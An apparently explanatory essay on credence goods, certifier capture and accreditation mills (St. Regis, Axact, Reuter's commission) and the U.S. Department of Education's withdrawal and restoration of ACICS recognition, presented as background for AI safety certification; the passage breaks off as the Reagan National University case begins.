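# Accreditation Mills, Captured Certifiers and the Market for AI Safety Certification

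## What certifiers and accreditors do, and two ways they fail

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that something meets specific requirements. The certifier examines a product, project or organisation against those requirements and issues a certificate if it passes. Farms, factories and hospitals have bought certificates for decades. AI companies have recently begun to buy them too, and some governments now want outside audits of AI written into law. How far anyone should trust a certificate depends a good deal on who pays the certifier and who can discipline it when it makes mistakes.

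### The buyer's problem

Economists sort goods by when the buyer learns how good they are. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives the examples of clothes, which a shopper can look over before paying, and wine, which a drinker can judge after opening the bottle. With other goods the buyer may never find out. Darby and Karni called these credence goods in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), because the buyer has to take their quality on trust.

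Car repair is the standard example. A driver whose car runs again cannot tell whether it needed a new engine or a small adjustment, as *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) points out. The paper also cites a Swiss study of seven major operations, in which the average person was a third more likely to have one than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family, apparently because patients who could judge the advice got different advice.

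The mechanic and the surgeon know both what the customer needs and what the customer got. Certification mostly deals with what the customer got, and a certificate takes the place of an inspection the customer cannot make. Someone eating an organic carrot cannot taste whether the farmer used synthetic fertiliser, and a company that buys a carbon offset cannot see whether a tonne of carbon dioxide stayed out of the air.

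Certification also changes what sellers earn, which explains why sellers are usually the ones who buy it. Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, shows this in a small model. Each seller has one good, whose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and is measured by what an informed buyer would pay. Buyers who cannot tell good from bad offer the average, 1/2, for everything, so the best sellers lose out. If an honest certifier reveals true quality for a fee *p*, a seller of quality *q* who buys the certificate keeps *q* − *p*, and one who does not gets what buyers think uncertified goods are worth on average. If everyone above some cut-off *t* certifies, uncertified goods average *t*/2. The seller at the cut-off is indifferent when *t* − *p* = *t*/2, so *t* = 2*p*. With a fee of 0.1, every seller above 0.2 buys the certificate, and uncertified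 goods sell for 0.1.

Once certificates are common, buyers take the lack of one as a sign of poor quality. That pushes honest sellers to get certified and gives sellers of poor products a strong reason to want a certificate they do not deserve.

### The chain behind a certificate

A buyer who relies on a certificate has to trust the certifier instead of the seller. Most established certification systems therefore use a chain of bodies, each checking the next.

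The first is the standard setter, which writes the rules. The best known, ISO, does not inspect companies or issue certificates, so the phrase "ISO certified" is misleading. ISO also forbids the use of its logo in connection with certification. According to ISO's *How to become a certification body*, people sometimes assume ISO issued a certificate because it bears the standard's number, when the certifier issued it in its own name and is responsible for it. ISO earns money from selling copies of its standards and has little power over anyone further down the chain. It directs complaints about a certificate to the certifier first. If that fails, it offers to help the parties talk but does not guarantee a resolution.

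The next link is the certifier, usually a private firm, which checks a client against the standard. The client chooses and pays the certifier, and this client-pays model prevails in most of the markets examined here. Under ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2015), the rulebook for certifiers of management systems (ISO/IEC 17021-1), the certifier keeps the authority to refuse, suspend or withdraw a certificate. But the client can drop the certifier and hire another. ISO advises companies to evaluate several certifiers before choosing one, which is sensible for a company looking for competence or a fair price. The same freedom allows certifier shopping, in which a company picks, or moves to, the certifier most likely to approve it.

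Clause 4.2.2 of ISO's rulebook acknowledges that a certifier's revenue comes from its clients and calls this "a potential threat to impartiality". Other clauses name further threats, including a certifier auditing a system on which it has itself advised, and an auditor who fears that the client will replace them. ISO requires certifiers to identify such conflicts, document how they reduce them, consult interested parties and turn down work where the threat is unacceptable. Certifiers mostly apply these procedures to themselves, and their revenue still comes from their clients.

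An accreditor judges whether certifiers are competent and impartial. It is usually a single national body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom or Accredia in Italy. Certifiers generally pay their accreditor for its assessments, just as clients pay certifiers, but they have less room to shop around because most countries have only one accreditor. An accreditor can examine a certifier's accounts for problems as well as its files. Accredia (2020) treats a certifier's dependence on a single or dominant client as a risk to impartiality and increases surveillance in response.

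An accreditor's strongest sanction is to withdraw accreditation. How much this hurts a certifier depends on whether anyone insists on accreditation. In most fields it is voluntary, and a certifier can keep selling certificates without it. ISO cautions that a certifier without accreditation is not necessarily disreputable.

The accreditors answer to an international body, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated. Global ACI (2026) describes itself as a not-for-profit society registered in New Zealand, created to merge the International Accreditation Forum and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation. It runs an arrangement under which accreditation in one member's country counts in the others. The accreditors are among its members and their staff help to run it, so at this level they oversee one another. UKAS, for example, takes part in the committee responsible for the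 recognition arrangement.

Governments become involved when they make something depend on a certificate, such as permission to sell or access to public money. They then have to decide whose judgments to accept, a decision called recognition. A government can also withdraw recognition from an accreditor, which is the most severe sanction in the chain where public money is at stake.

Most of the money in the chain therefore comes from the company being inspected. The chain exists for the buyers' benefit, but they pay none of these bodies directly and cannot remove any of them.

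There is a case for letting sellers pay, even though it sounds like an obvious design fault. Stahl and Strausz (2017) argue that certification reveals more to the market when sellers buy it than when buyers do. A seller's decision to seek a certificate is itself informative, as in the model above, and a certifier that sells to buyers has an incentive to keep the market opaque. Their argument does not address the separate problem of certifiers going easy on their clients.

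### Colleges in the United States

In American higher education, an accreditor judges the college directly, with no certifier in between, so it does the job that a certifier does in other markets. A college accreditor that fails should therefore be compared with a lax certifier of farms or factories. The federal government oversees college accreditors.

The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Accreditation of Higher Education in the United States* (2024) describes how college accreditation works. Colleges formed the first associations in the late nineteenth century, partly to settle where high school ended and college began, and reviewed one another as a condition of membership. Accreditation still relies on peer review. A college writes a study of itself, a team made up mainly of volunteer academics and administrators visits, and the accreditor's commission decides whether to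 accredit it. Renewal may come after a few years or as many as ten. Accreditors get most of their income from annual dues and review fees paid by the colleges they accredit.

The federal government made about $114.1 billion in student aid available in fiscal 2023, and only students at colleges with a recognised accreditor can receive it. Federal law bars the Department of Education from controlling what colleges teach, so it leaves the judgment of quality to private accreditors and judges only the accreditors. As of March 2024 it recognised 37 for the purpose of student aid. The department can revoke recognition from an accreditor it finds ineffective, and an accreditor can withdraw a college's accreditation. Both are serious decisions, because a college that loses its accreditation may lose most of its income.

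Federal recognition of accreditors dates from 1952, when Congress was paying for Korean War veterans to study. The law contained few criteria for recognising accreditors until 1992, when Congress added a detailed set after complaints of fraud and abuse among for-profit schools. Under a final rule released on 29 October 2026, which takes effect in July 2027, a new accreditor no longer has to operate for two years before it seeks recognition (Spitalniak, 2026, *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul*). It can instead meet alternative criteria, such as having standards and procedures in place and at least one application from a college or programme. More accreditors may give colleges an alternative to slow or rigid ones, but they also give weak colleges more places to seek accreditation.

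### Mills and captured certifiers

An accreditation mill is an unrecognized accreditor that grants status with little or no review, often to degree mills, which sell qualifications for little or no study. *Accreditation Mills*, a guide from INQAAHE, an international network of quality agencies in higher education, explains how this deceives careful students and employers. They ask whether a college is accredited, and the mill lets the college answer yes. To detect the deception, they would also have to ask who recognizes the accreditor.

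An accreditor is a mill if it does no real review, and a lack of recognition does not by itself prove this. The U.S. Department of Education's *Diploma Mills and Accreditation* warns readers to treat unrecognised accreditors with caution, but adds that some may have high standards or be working towards recognition. Others cannot apply, because the department considers an accreditor only if its schools need recognition to join a federal programme.

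A mill imitates the accreditation chain from outside it. No accreditor or government department can expel it, because none ever admitted it, so stopping it depends on fraud law and on buyers who check a list of accredited bodies.

A captured certifier holds genuine accreditation or recognition and employs real inspectors, but it has come to serve the clients it judges and no longer refuses them certification. Checking a list of accredited or recognised certifiers does not expose it, because it is listed. Strausz uses a narrower definition, in which a certifier takes a bribe for a favourable verdict and may also save itself the cost of inspecting. The bribe need not be cash; it can be other lucrative work from the same client. In practice there may be no bargain at all. A certifier that fears losing a client can become more lenient with each renewal, and its auditors may sincerely believe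 that they are being reasonable.

Strausz judged that actual cases of capture were relatively rare and that certifiers generally resist the pressure, but he didn't count cases, and any count would miss those nobody discovered. In his model, reputation keeps certifiers honest because buyers learn a good's true quality once they have used it, and they desert a certifier after its first false report. Buyers of organic carrots or carbon offsets don't learn the true quality through use, so the certifier's reputation suffers only when somebody else discovers the false report and publishes it.

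### Telling capture from incompetence

Certifiers may also issue bad certificates because an inspector lacks training, has too little time, or uses a method that cannot detect the fault in question. ISO treats competence and impartiality as separate principles, and it notes that every audit relies on a sample, so even a good one can miss things. From outside, a certifier that cannot detect problems looks much like one that chooses to ignore them. A certifier that skimps on checks to save money, while its clients know and do not mind, falls between capture and incompetence, but is closer to capture because the clients are getting what they want.

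Pass rates are the easiest evidence to collect, but they are easy to misread. A certifier that approves nearly everyone may be captured, or its clients may wait to apply until they are ready. It is more useful to check whether a certifier passes similar clients more often than its rivals do, and whether clients come to it after another certifier has refused them.

A back-check is a second inspection of the same site or system, made to test the first inspector's report. It works best when the client does not pay for it. If the first inspector was merely bad at the job, some of the mistakes should go against the client, whereas capture produces mistakes in the client's favour. This test is imperfect because overlooking a fault is easier than inventing one, so honest incompetence also tends to favour the client. The evidence of capture is much stronger if the misses increase with the client's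 share of the certifier's income, because poor training would not produce that pattern.

Payment records can show a motive for leniency, such as dependence on a dominant client or a consulting contract alongside the audit. On their own they prove little, since under the client-pays model even honest certifiers are paid by the companies they certify.

A certifier's response to a complaint is often the most revealing evidence. It may not have known about the fault until then, but ISO expects certifiers to investigate complaints and act on the valid ones. A certifier that had only made a mistake can re-examine the case and withdraw the certificate. If it renews the certificate without investigating, it can no longer reasonably claim that it didn't know about the fault.

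Little of this evidence is public. Certifiers disclose whether a certificate is valid, but they must protect their clients' confidential information, so the facts tend to come out through regulators, courts, researchers and journalists, often years later. AI certification is too new to have much of a record. According to the think tank CEPA, ISO and its sister body, the IEC, published their standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, only in December 2023, and the rules for those who certify against it, ISO/IEC 42006, in 2025. Certification and accreditation in higher education, organic food and carbon offsets have existed long enough for outsiders to have examined them, so those fields come first.

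## Accreditation mills: the unrecognised accreditors behind degree mills

Fake accreditors appeared after fake degrees, once accreditation had become valuable. In 1876 John Eaton, the US Commissioner of Education, made the earliest documented mention of degree mills, calling them a disgrace to American education. *Degree Mills*, a history that JRCERT, an accreditor of radiography courses, reprinted from the Council for Higher Education Accreditation (CHEA), records his remark. CHEA, a private association, and the Department of Education both recognise accreditors.

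### How accreditation became worth faking

The GI Bill of 1944 paid for millions of Second World War veterans to study, and degree mills multiplied to take the money. The fraud was so widespread that Congress tied the 1952 benefits for Korean War veterans to accreditation. That reduced the fraud, but it also gave mills a reason to claim accreditation, often from bodies they had set up themselves.

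A school with an invented accreditor should not qualify for federal student aid, but its accreditation can satisfy an employer who never looks up the accreditor. Schoolteachers have been good customers for mills because most American school districts link pay to further study.

*The Diploma-Mill Scam* (Wolcott, 1990) describes the case of Charlie Nichols, a choral-music teacher in Kentucky who stood to gain up to $8,000 a year from a doctorate. In 1981 he saw an advertisement for North American University, which offered a combined master's and doctorate by correspondence, and he paid $4,800. Nichols did ask whether the university was accredited, and it gave him its accreditor's telephone number so that he could check. He wrote papers for two years and then a 278-page dissertation, which came back marked "address unknown". The FBI was already investigating the school under Operation Dipscam,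 which by 1990 had produced 22 convictions and closed some 40 to 50 mills. Wolcott found that in most such schemes the same person ran the school and the accreditor.

Although selling Nichols a worthless degree was fraud, no American law stopped a private group from calling itself an accreditor. INQAAHE's *Degree Mills and Accreditation Mills* (2011) explains that the word "accreditation" has no legal protection, so anyone can claim to accredit. The Vindicator's *Few laws exist to put diploma mills out of business* reports that running an unaccredited university was also legal, although posting a fraudulent diploma was not. The Federal Trade Commission has regulated the use of the word "accredited" since 1998, but Park and Craddock's *Diploma Mills* (2017) found that many unaccredited operators used it anyway, while others advertised their degrees as "legal" instead.

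The states were supposed to decide which schools could award degrees, but some did little to vet them. Around 1990 Louisiana registered any organisation that filled in a form, so a mill could truthfully advertise that it met all the state's legal requirements. Missouri exempted non-profit schools owned by religious denominations from its approval process. When California and Arizona tightened their rules, most of their bogus schools left.

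The U.S. Department of Education cautions that accreditors' lack of recognition "does not mean that they do not have high standards of quality." This is fair to honest accreditors, but it also lets a fraudulent one claim high standards without contradicting the department's website. On the same page, the department warns that "Any institution can claim to be accredited."

### The college that taught from a Little Golden Book

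Missouri's religious exemption suited the International Accrediting Commission for Schools, Colleges, and Theological Seminaries, which George Reuter Jr. and his wife Helen ran from Holden without federal recognition. By early 1989 it had accredited 130 institutions in the state, many of which claimed religious affiliations, according to Jennings (1989), in *Accreditor Was ‘for the Birds,’ State Found*.

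Erich Vieth, an assistant attorney general, had heard complaints that several of these were degree mills. In October 1988 his office invented the Eastern Missouri Business College and asked the commission to accredit it. Staff rented an office and furniture in St. Louis on Monday, hosted Reuter on Wednesday and left by Friday. They wanted the college to be an obvious fake. Its seal carried a Latin motto meaning "Education is for the birds", its advisory board included the Three Stooges and the pig from a television comedy, and its marine biology text was *The Little Golden Book of Fishes*. The faculty were volunteers with fake degrees. Reuter stayed about six hours, examined no records, interviewed none of the faculty and accredited the college.

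An invented college gives a clearer test of an accreditor than rechecking a real one, because the investigators knew the right answer in advance. An honest accreditor might miss a weak course at a real college, but it is hard to see how it could fail to notice that the college did not exist. Reuter did make a site visit. CHEA's *Important Questions About “Diploma Mills” and “Accreditation Mills”*, a checklist for students, treats the lack of site visits as a warning sign, and this is the only point on which his commission would have passed.

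Missouri had no law against bad accrediting, so the state sued the Reuters under its consumer-fraud law. Their lawyer said the couple had a long record of integrity in the field. Jennings (1990) reported in *Anatomy Of A Sting* that in the autumn of 1989 a judge ordered Reuter to stop accrediting in Missouri and to pay the state $15,000. The order did not apply in other states. The payment came to about $115 for each institution he had accredited in Missouri. Neither of Jennings's articles mentions what Reuter charged the institutions, so they don't show whether the penalty exceeded his earnings.

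### St. Regis University and the Liberian embassy

Reuter's commission had no government behind it. The owners of St. Regis University set out to buy one.

Dixie and Steven Randock sold degrees over the internet from Washington state and Idaho between 1999 and 2005. They charged $350 to $400 for a high school diploma and $500 to $1,200 for a university degree, according to the plea agreement quoted in Trotter's *As Diploma-Fraud Bill Advances, Operators Admit to Online Scam* (2008). One of their schools, St. Regis, had no courses, and none of the employees who made up its transcripts had finished high school. HeraldNet's *Diploma mill operator gets 3 years behind bars* reports that the Randocks sold about 10,000 degrees from 121 fictitious schools to more than 9,000 people, along with counterfeit diplomas from 66 real universities.

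In 2002 the Randocks sent Richard Novak, a former car salesman, to the Liberian embassy in Washington to seek accreditation. The deputy chief of mission, Abdulah Dunbar, asked for $4,000 and accepted $2,250, according to Gollin's *When Criminals Control the Ministry of Education*. This was roughly what St. Regis earned from selling two to five degrees. Liberia was near the end of a civil war, and its officials could be bribed for small sums.

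The Randocks then paid for favourable answers to the questions a careful employer would ask. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Information* (2006), the charges against Novak, sets out how:

- Novak offered embassy employees about $400 a month to tell callers that Liberia had accredited St. Regis.
- The Randocks owned a "National Board of Education", incorporated in Liberia, and officials were in a position to issue letters describing it as a genuine accreditor.
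- They also owned the centre that verified transcripts.
- When Oregon's authorities took an interest, a Liberian official signed a letter, drafted by one of the conspirators, stating that St. Regis was not a diploma mill.

Novak also travelled to Monrovia to help pay more than $44,000 in cash bribes. Gollin writes that by the end of 2003 the Randocks controlled the Liberian education ministry's list of recognised universities and were selling Liberian accreditation to other mills. The next year they began selling ready-made universities. They also bribed or tried to bribe people in Russia, India and Italy, according to HeraldNet's *Diploma mill operators offered overseas bribes*.

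Liberia's government listed St. Regis for a time, so it was not simply an unrecognised fraud. Gollin, a physicist who served on CHEA's board, argues that the listing still gave St. Regis no legal authority to award degrees, because it sold them from two American states that had never licensed it. If the Randocks had moved their servers and staff to Liberia, they might have complied with Liberian law while still teaching nobody. Gollin concludes that government permission to grant degrees is necessary for a legitimate university but not sufficient.

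The recognition fooled people whose job was to check credentials. In 2003 several teachers and administrators in Georgia used St. Regis degrees to qualify for state pay raises. State officials had accepted the degrees because a credential-evaluation firm in Florida vouched for them. Another sign of respectability was membership of a well-regarded association of college registrars, but the association sold it for a fee without screening, as Education Week (2004) reported. Georgia later downgraded the certification of 12 educators, some of whom said they were victims.

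Gollin began collecting information on degree mills after one of them sent spam to his university's computers. *Higher education oversight and accreditation*, a University of Illinois page on his work, credits the events that followed, together with reporting by journalists in three cities, with triggering the federal investigation. In July 2005 Novak met three Secret Service agents posing as investors who wanted accreditation for a technical university, and Dunbar joined them four hours later to discuss his fee. Dunbar asked for $5,000 and a paid trip home to finalise the accreditation, according to court documents cited by The Spokesman-Review, and a hidden camera recorded him.

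Police and federal agents raided seven sites the following month, and all eight defendants eventually pleaded guilty. The Randocks each got three years in prison. Steven Randock also forfeited his interest in more than $500,000 in cash and bank accounts, some property and a Jaguar. The US attorney's office put sales at nearly $6.3 million, according to South China Morning Post's *It looks good, it's worthless*, so the Monrovia bribes came to less than one per cent of sales. New York City fined 14 firefighters a total of more than $135,000 for submitting St. Regis degrees to try to win promotion.

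### Axact's universities and their accreditors

Axact, a software company in Karachi, invented its accreditors instead of bribing a ministry. Walsh's May 2015 New York Times investigation, *Fake Diplomas, Real Cash*, described hundreds of universities and high schools that existed only on websites, with actors playing the professors. A shorter version in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, *Pakistani firm is at center of vast fake degree scam*, reports at least 370 sites and more than 2,000 people on the company's payroll.

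The fake accreditors had their own websites, which were meant to reassure customers, according to the newspaper's list of Axact sites, reproduced in Aboard the Democracy Train's *Tracking Axact's Websites*. These sites also helped to expose the company. Supposedly unrelated universities linked to the same fictitious accreditors, used identical graphics and code, and mostly routed their traffic through the same two servers. Five former employees confirmed that Axact had made many of the sites.

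Axact's prices started at $350 for a high school diploma and rose above $4,000 for a doctorate, according to EdSurge's *Axact Capitalizes on Booming Non-Accredited Online Diploma Market* (2015). Many customers knew what they were buying, but others thought they had enrolled on a course, and Axact took far more than the list price from some of them. A junior accountant in Abu Dhabi, whom the Times called Mohan, paid $3,300 for an online master's degree that never began. Callers posing as American and Emirati officials then pressed him for $7,500 for an English-language certificate, another $7,500 for a State Department authentication, and $18,000 to legalise the degree locally. Yasser Jamshaid, a former employee, left Axact with records of payments by 22 customers totalling more than $600,000, an average of over $27,000 each. He later helped Mohan recover $31,300.

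Each new stamp reassured the customer about the last one and brought in another payment. Park and Craddock say that accreditation mills in general serve the same two purposes, lending credibility to bogus schools and earning their operators extra revenue.

Some victims asked about accreditation before they paid. One American needed a high school diploma to apply to college, and the applicant's mother telephoned Belford, an Axact school, before sending $300. The person who answered said that Belford was accredited. A diploma arrived about three weeks later, without any classes, and the family celebrated. Belford claimed accreditation from two fraudulent bodies with official-sounding names, one of which was the International Accreditation Agency for Online Universities.

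Former students brought a class action against Belford, one of Axact's schools, in 2009. In 2012 a judge ordered the defendants to pay $22.7 million to 30,000 plaintiffs, around $760 each. By May 2015 none of the plaintiffs had received anything, according to the Times report quoted in Techdirt's *NYTimes Exposes Giant Fake Diploma Mill Operating Out Of Pakistan*. According to Clark's *How to Spot a Fake*, Pakistani authorities arrested five Axact executives after the Times investigation. By December 2017 a court in Pakistan had acquitted the main defendant, but proceedings there continued after the verdict.

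American prosecutors prosecuted one executive, vice president Umair Hamid. They alleged that the scheme had collected at least $140 million from tens of thousands of people, Inside Higher Ed reported. Hamid pleaded guilty in 2017 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. Dawn reported that he was sentenced to 21 months in prison and ordered to forfeit $5,303,020, less than four per cent of the alleged takings.

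### Names, lists and web addresses

Degree mills rely on hurried readers mistaking their names for those of real universities. Wolcott found a "Darthmouth College" and a "Stamford University", and Axact ran a "Columbiana". Their accreditors do the same, and one modelled its name on the Council on Postsecondary Accreditation, a genuine body at the time. In Kenya, a learning centre sold courses from the Cambridge Association of Managers and the Oxford Association of Management, neither of which had a working relationship with the universities. Both associations claimed accreditation from a British "Quality Assurance Commission", which belonged to a Malaysian businessman. The British education authorities did not recognise it.

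INQAAHE points out that an accreditor with a single client looks suspicious, so a bogus one usually serves several schools. CHEA warns students that some accreditors also publish the names of real colleges that never applied and do not know they are listed. A student who recognises one university on the list may assume that the others are of the same standard. Degree mills also add their own accreditor's name to lists of legitimate accreditors. Some bogus accreditors copy the wording that real ones use to describe themselves, and some offer "permanent" accreditation with no later review, which a genuine accreditor would not offer.

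A .edu address can mislead in the same way. Since 2001 only colleges with a recognised accreditor have been able to register a new one, but existing holders kept theirs. Park and Craddock report Gollin's 2015 estimate that about 2,400 of roughly 7,000 .edu addresses belonged to organisations that would no longer qualify. These included a firehouse and dozens of diploma mills.

Nobody has a good count of accreditation mills. Park and Craddock cite an estimate of about 1,000 in the United States, but they also give "more than 1,000" for American degree mills. The two figures are hard to reconcile if one accreditor usually serves several mills. The Congressional Research Service's *Diploma Mills* cites estimates that several hundred degree mills operate at any time and that the trade as a whole takes in more than $500 million a year.

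### Lists of recognised accreditors

The main defence against accreditation mills is to publish lists of recognised accreditors. In the United States the Department of Education lists the accreditors it recognises and, separately, the colleges those accreditors have approved, which it calls the "positive list". CHEA publishes its own lists. In Europe the register EQAR lists the quality agencies it considers credible, and its *Accreditation and diploma mills* describes this "white list" as a way of preventing mills from gaining credibility. Nichols had only a telephone number from the school itself, but a student who looks up the accreditor as well as the college will catch an invented accreditor in minutes.

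Some states have also listed the mills. According to an account CHEA published, Michigan named roughly 600 alleged mills while Oregon named 260, which suggests how uncertain such lists are. A mill can reopen under a new name before anyone updates them. Naming a mill also risks a lawsuit. John Bear, an education consultant whose 1988 guide named more than 350 mills, left out others because he lacked sufficient proof and did "not enjoy being sued".

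Lists of recognised bodies avoid most of that trouble but have other gaps. Some legitimate religious schools choose not to appear on them, and colleges still working towards accreditation often aren't listed yet. Absence from a list is a reason to ask further questions, but a mill will have answers ready. Lists also depend on the honesty of the people who keep them. UNESCO's international portal, for example, relies on national authorities to supply and update the entries for their own countries. That works well where the ministry is honest but, as St. Regis showed, can fail where it isn't.

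The Higher Education Opportunity Act of 2008 put a definition of "diploma mill" into federal law. Four years earlier, the chairman of a subcommittee of the House Committee on Education and the Workforce had told a hearing on the subject that no formal legal definition existed. Under the Act, a diploma mill charges for degrees or certificates that can pass as proof of a completed programme, requires little or no coursework, and lacks accreditation from a recognised accreditor. All three conditions must be met, so the definition excludes unaccredited colleges that really teach, the honest exceptions that the Department of Education allows for.

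The definition accepts accreditors recognised by the Secretary of Education, another federal agency or a state government, but also by any "other organisation or association that recognises accrediting agencies", such as CHEA. Read literally, that last phrase could cover an association that a mill had invented to recognise its invented accreditor. A court might well reject that reading, but the wording does not clearly rule it out.

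Congress also did less with the definition than its sponsors wanted. Trotter describes a House bill that would have created a diploma mill task force and directed the Federal Trade Commission to treat the sale of bogus degrees as an unfair and deceptive practice. Negotiators scaled back the diploma mill provisions in the final act but kept some, including a duty on the Secretary of Education to help publicise ways to identify mills.

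### When the buyer wants a false credential

Public information helps people like Nichols, but it does much less to deter buyers who know the degree is worthless and want it anyway. Allen Ezell, the FBI agent who led Dipscam, found it hard to believe that many customers were duped, given how many clues the mills left. A federal audit in 2003 and 2004 found 463 federal employees with degrees from just three alleged mills, and the auditors thought the true number was considerably higher.

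For a buyer like this, the accreditor exists to fool the employer. The list still works if the employer consults it, and CHEA's history argues that the market would shrink substantially if every employer did. But an employer who relies on someone else's check, as Georgia did, depends on that check being sound. Even an up-to-date list won't expose a counterfeit degree from a real university, because the university is on it. The employer can detect the counterfeit only by asking the university whether it awarded the degree. The University of Toronto set up an online service for this after a newspaper found forgeries of its degrees on sale.

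Some states have penalised people who use mill degrees. Oregon warned people who presented them for employment and fined them if they did it again. In Texas, using one to gain a job or a place at college can bring up to six months in jail and a fine of up to $2,000. CHEA's history suggests that such laws may be more effective than prosecuting the mills, which can move or rename themselves. But in 2008 only nine states broadly restricted the use of unaccredited degrees to get a job or a raise. Federal prosecutors have seldom pursued buyers, and in 1990 Ezell could recall only two cases, against a postal worker and a psychiatrist at a state mental hospital.

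Demand for fake degrees continues. In October 2026, The Express Tribune's *27 Dow University employees found with fake degrees* (2026) reported new cases in Pakistan. In the United States, a Maryland man recently received 21 months in prison for his part in a scheme described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland Man Sentenced for Selling Fraudulent Nursing Diplomas, Transcripts, and Nursing Licenses*. He charged $17,000 for a registered nursing degree, according to WMAR's *Laurel man sent to federal prison for selling phony nursing diplomas, transcripts*. That is about fourteen times the price of the most expensive St. Regis degree. Some of his customers then obtained real licences from the state's nursing board, which probably explains why they were willing to pay so much.

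## ACICS, a recognised college accreditor that lost its recognition

The Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS) accredited Corinthian Colleges and ITT Technical Institute, two for-profit chains that collapsed. ACICS was on the U.S. Department of Education's list, so looking it up would not have warned a student away from either chain. It dated from 1912 and had held federal recognition since 1956, according to the department's Office of Inspector General in *The Department's Recognition of the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools* (2021). By 2016 it oversaw 245 institutions with roughly 600,000 students, which had received $4.76 billion in federal aid the year before, according to figures quoted in ACEI's *ACICS Gets Nixed* (2016). The department withdrew its recognition in 2016, restored it in 2018 and withdrew it for good in 2022.

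### Why ACICS had reason to say yes

Corinthian shut down in 2015 amid lawsuits and investigations over deceptive recruiting and poor programmes. AlterNet (2016) reported that ITT had more than 40,000 students at over 130 campuses and received nearly $800 million in federal aid in the 2013 school year. ITT closed later in 2016.

ACICS depended on dues and fees from colleges that needed its approval to draw federal aid, so turning away a chain with 130 campuses would have hurt its own budget. ProPublica found that two-thirds of the commissioners who made its decisions had worked as executives at for-profit colleges while sitting on the council, according to the consumer group Truth in Advertising. Colleges always judge one another in peer review, but these reviewers ran businesses that could have lost a lot of money from a strict ruling.

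ProPublica also found that only 35 per cent of students at ACICS colleges graduated, though that may partly reflect which students the colleges enrolled. The U.S. Department of Education had little power to insist on anything better, because federal law bars it from setting criteria for accreditors' standards on student achievement. Some accreditors set low thresholds for student achievement and others relied on thresholds that the colleges had chosen, according to the department's *Education Department Establishes Enhanced Federal Aid Participation Requirements for ACICS-accredited Colleges*.

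Job placement rates caused ACICS the most trouble. Colleges used them in advertising and reported them to ACICS, and several allegedly inflated them. The allegations, many of them made by state attorneys general, contributed to 11 of the 21 failings that the U.S. Department of Education found at ACICS in 2016, according to the department's *Corrected Senior Department Official's Response to ACICS* (2018). ACICS later built a system to verify the rates by contacting graduates and employers. Few other accreditors had one.

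The department had an earlier chance to act. In 2011 it told ACICS to show within a year that it met 14 recognition criteria, and in 2013 it accepted the resulting report and renewed recognition for three more years. Corinthian failed two years later. Center for American Progress' *The Unwatched Watchdogs* (2019) blames the department as well as the accreditors for such lapses. AACRAO's *Education Department Watchdog Criticizes Oversight of Accreditors* (2018) reported on an Inspector General's audit, which found that accreditors could "cherry-pick" the documents they sent in for review. An accreditor could therefore submit its file on its best college, from which the department would learn little about how it treats its worst.

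### The first removal

ACICS applied to renew its recognition in January 2016. In June, U.S. Department of Education staff found that it failed 21 criteria. According to the letter that later ended its recognition (U.S. Department of Education, 2021), the staff concluded that in many cases ACICS had known of misconduct at its colleges and had not properly addressed or reported it. That is evidence of capture, since an accreditor that merely lacked skill would not have known about the misconduct.

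The National Advisory Committee on Institutional Quality and Integrity, whose members the department and Congress appoint, voted 10 to 3 to remove ACICS's recognition. A senior official agreed in September, and Secretary John King rejected ACICS's appeal on 12 December, citing "a profound lack of compliance", as quoted in Fox Business' *Accreditor of for-profit colleges loses appeal to stay alive*.

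Withdrawing ACICS's recognition put real courses at risk, unlike the FBI's closure of a degree mill. About 900 college locations with some 600,000 students could have lost federal aid, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Education's Withdrawal of Its Recognition of ACICS*. Not all of those students received aid, and the department counted roughly 300,000 undergraduates who did. ITT had already warned investors that it could not promise to find another accreditor in time.

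Colleges accredited by ACICS had 18 months to find another recognised accreditor. Until then, the US Department of Education had to do part of the accreditor's work. It gave colleges ten days to accept new conditions and 30 days to submit plans for students to finish elsewhere if necessary. Colleges that fell behind in their search faced limits on enrolling new students and had to post letters of credit to cover taxpayers' losses if they closed.

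King answered the worry about students by saying that their interests "are best served by proper application of the recognition criteria." The disruption that removal would cause still gave ACICS some protection. If a department waits too long, more students will be enrolled at bad colleges when it acts, which makes acting harder.

### The court case and the restoration

ACICS sued three days after King's decision. In its *Complaint* (2016), it asked a federal court to review the decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions. ACICS mainly argued, correctly, that the department had ignored its evidence.

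In March 2016 officials working under King sent ACICS extra questions, some of which it had to answer by 16 May. The head of the accreditation staff warned that the staff could not read the answers before the advisory committee met in June, but the officials went ahead. Although ACICS met the deadline, the department did not consider the material it sent, which came to more than 36,000 pages according to the law firm Cooley (2018).

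On 23 March 2018 Judge Reggie Walton ruled that the department had broken the law by not considering evidence that ACICS had submitted. He added that ACICS's evidence on job placement checks appeared to contradict King's finding that the accreditor had made little progress. He sent the case back to the department, by then under Secretary Betsy DeVos, without deciding whether ACICS deserved recognition.

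DeVos restored recognition on 3 April and backdated it to December 2016, because after the ruling there was no final decision against ACICS. The colleges' 18 months would have run out in June.

ACICS had meanwhile applied for recognition as if it were a new accreditor. The department's staff reviewed the application and drafted a report finding that ACICS failed nearly 60 requirements, as The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Education Dept. Report Says No to a For-Profit Accreditor* describes. DeVos stopped the review because ACICS no longer needed the application, and the advisory committee never considered the draft. ACICS had not yet been able to correct any errors in it.

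DeVos instead gave the old case to Diane Auer Jones, the senior official responsible, and neither the accreditation staff nor the advisory committee took part. Jones found that ACICS met 19 of the 21 criteria and could meet the other two, on conflicts of interest and the competence of its representatives, within 12 months. She called the refusal to read ACICS's evidence "a strong sign that the Department had predetermined ACICS's destiny". DeVos agreed with Jones on 21 November 2018 and complained of "circular reasoning" in King's decision, UPI reported.

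### Reagan National University

While it was without recognition, ACICS had gone on accrediting colleges. One was Reagan National University in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, which had about 50 students when it applied in 2016. The department's 2021 letter sets out what happened:

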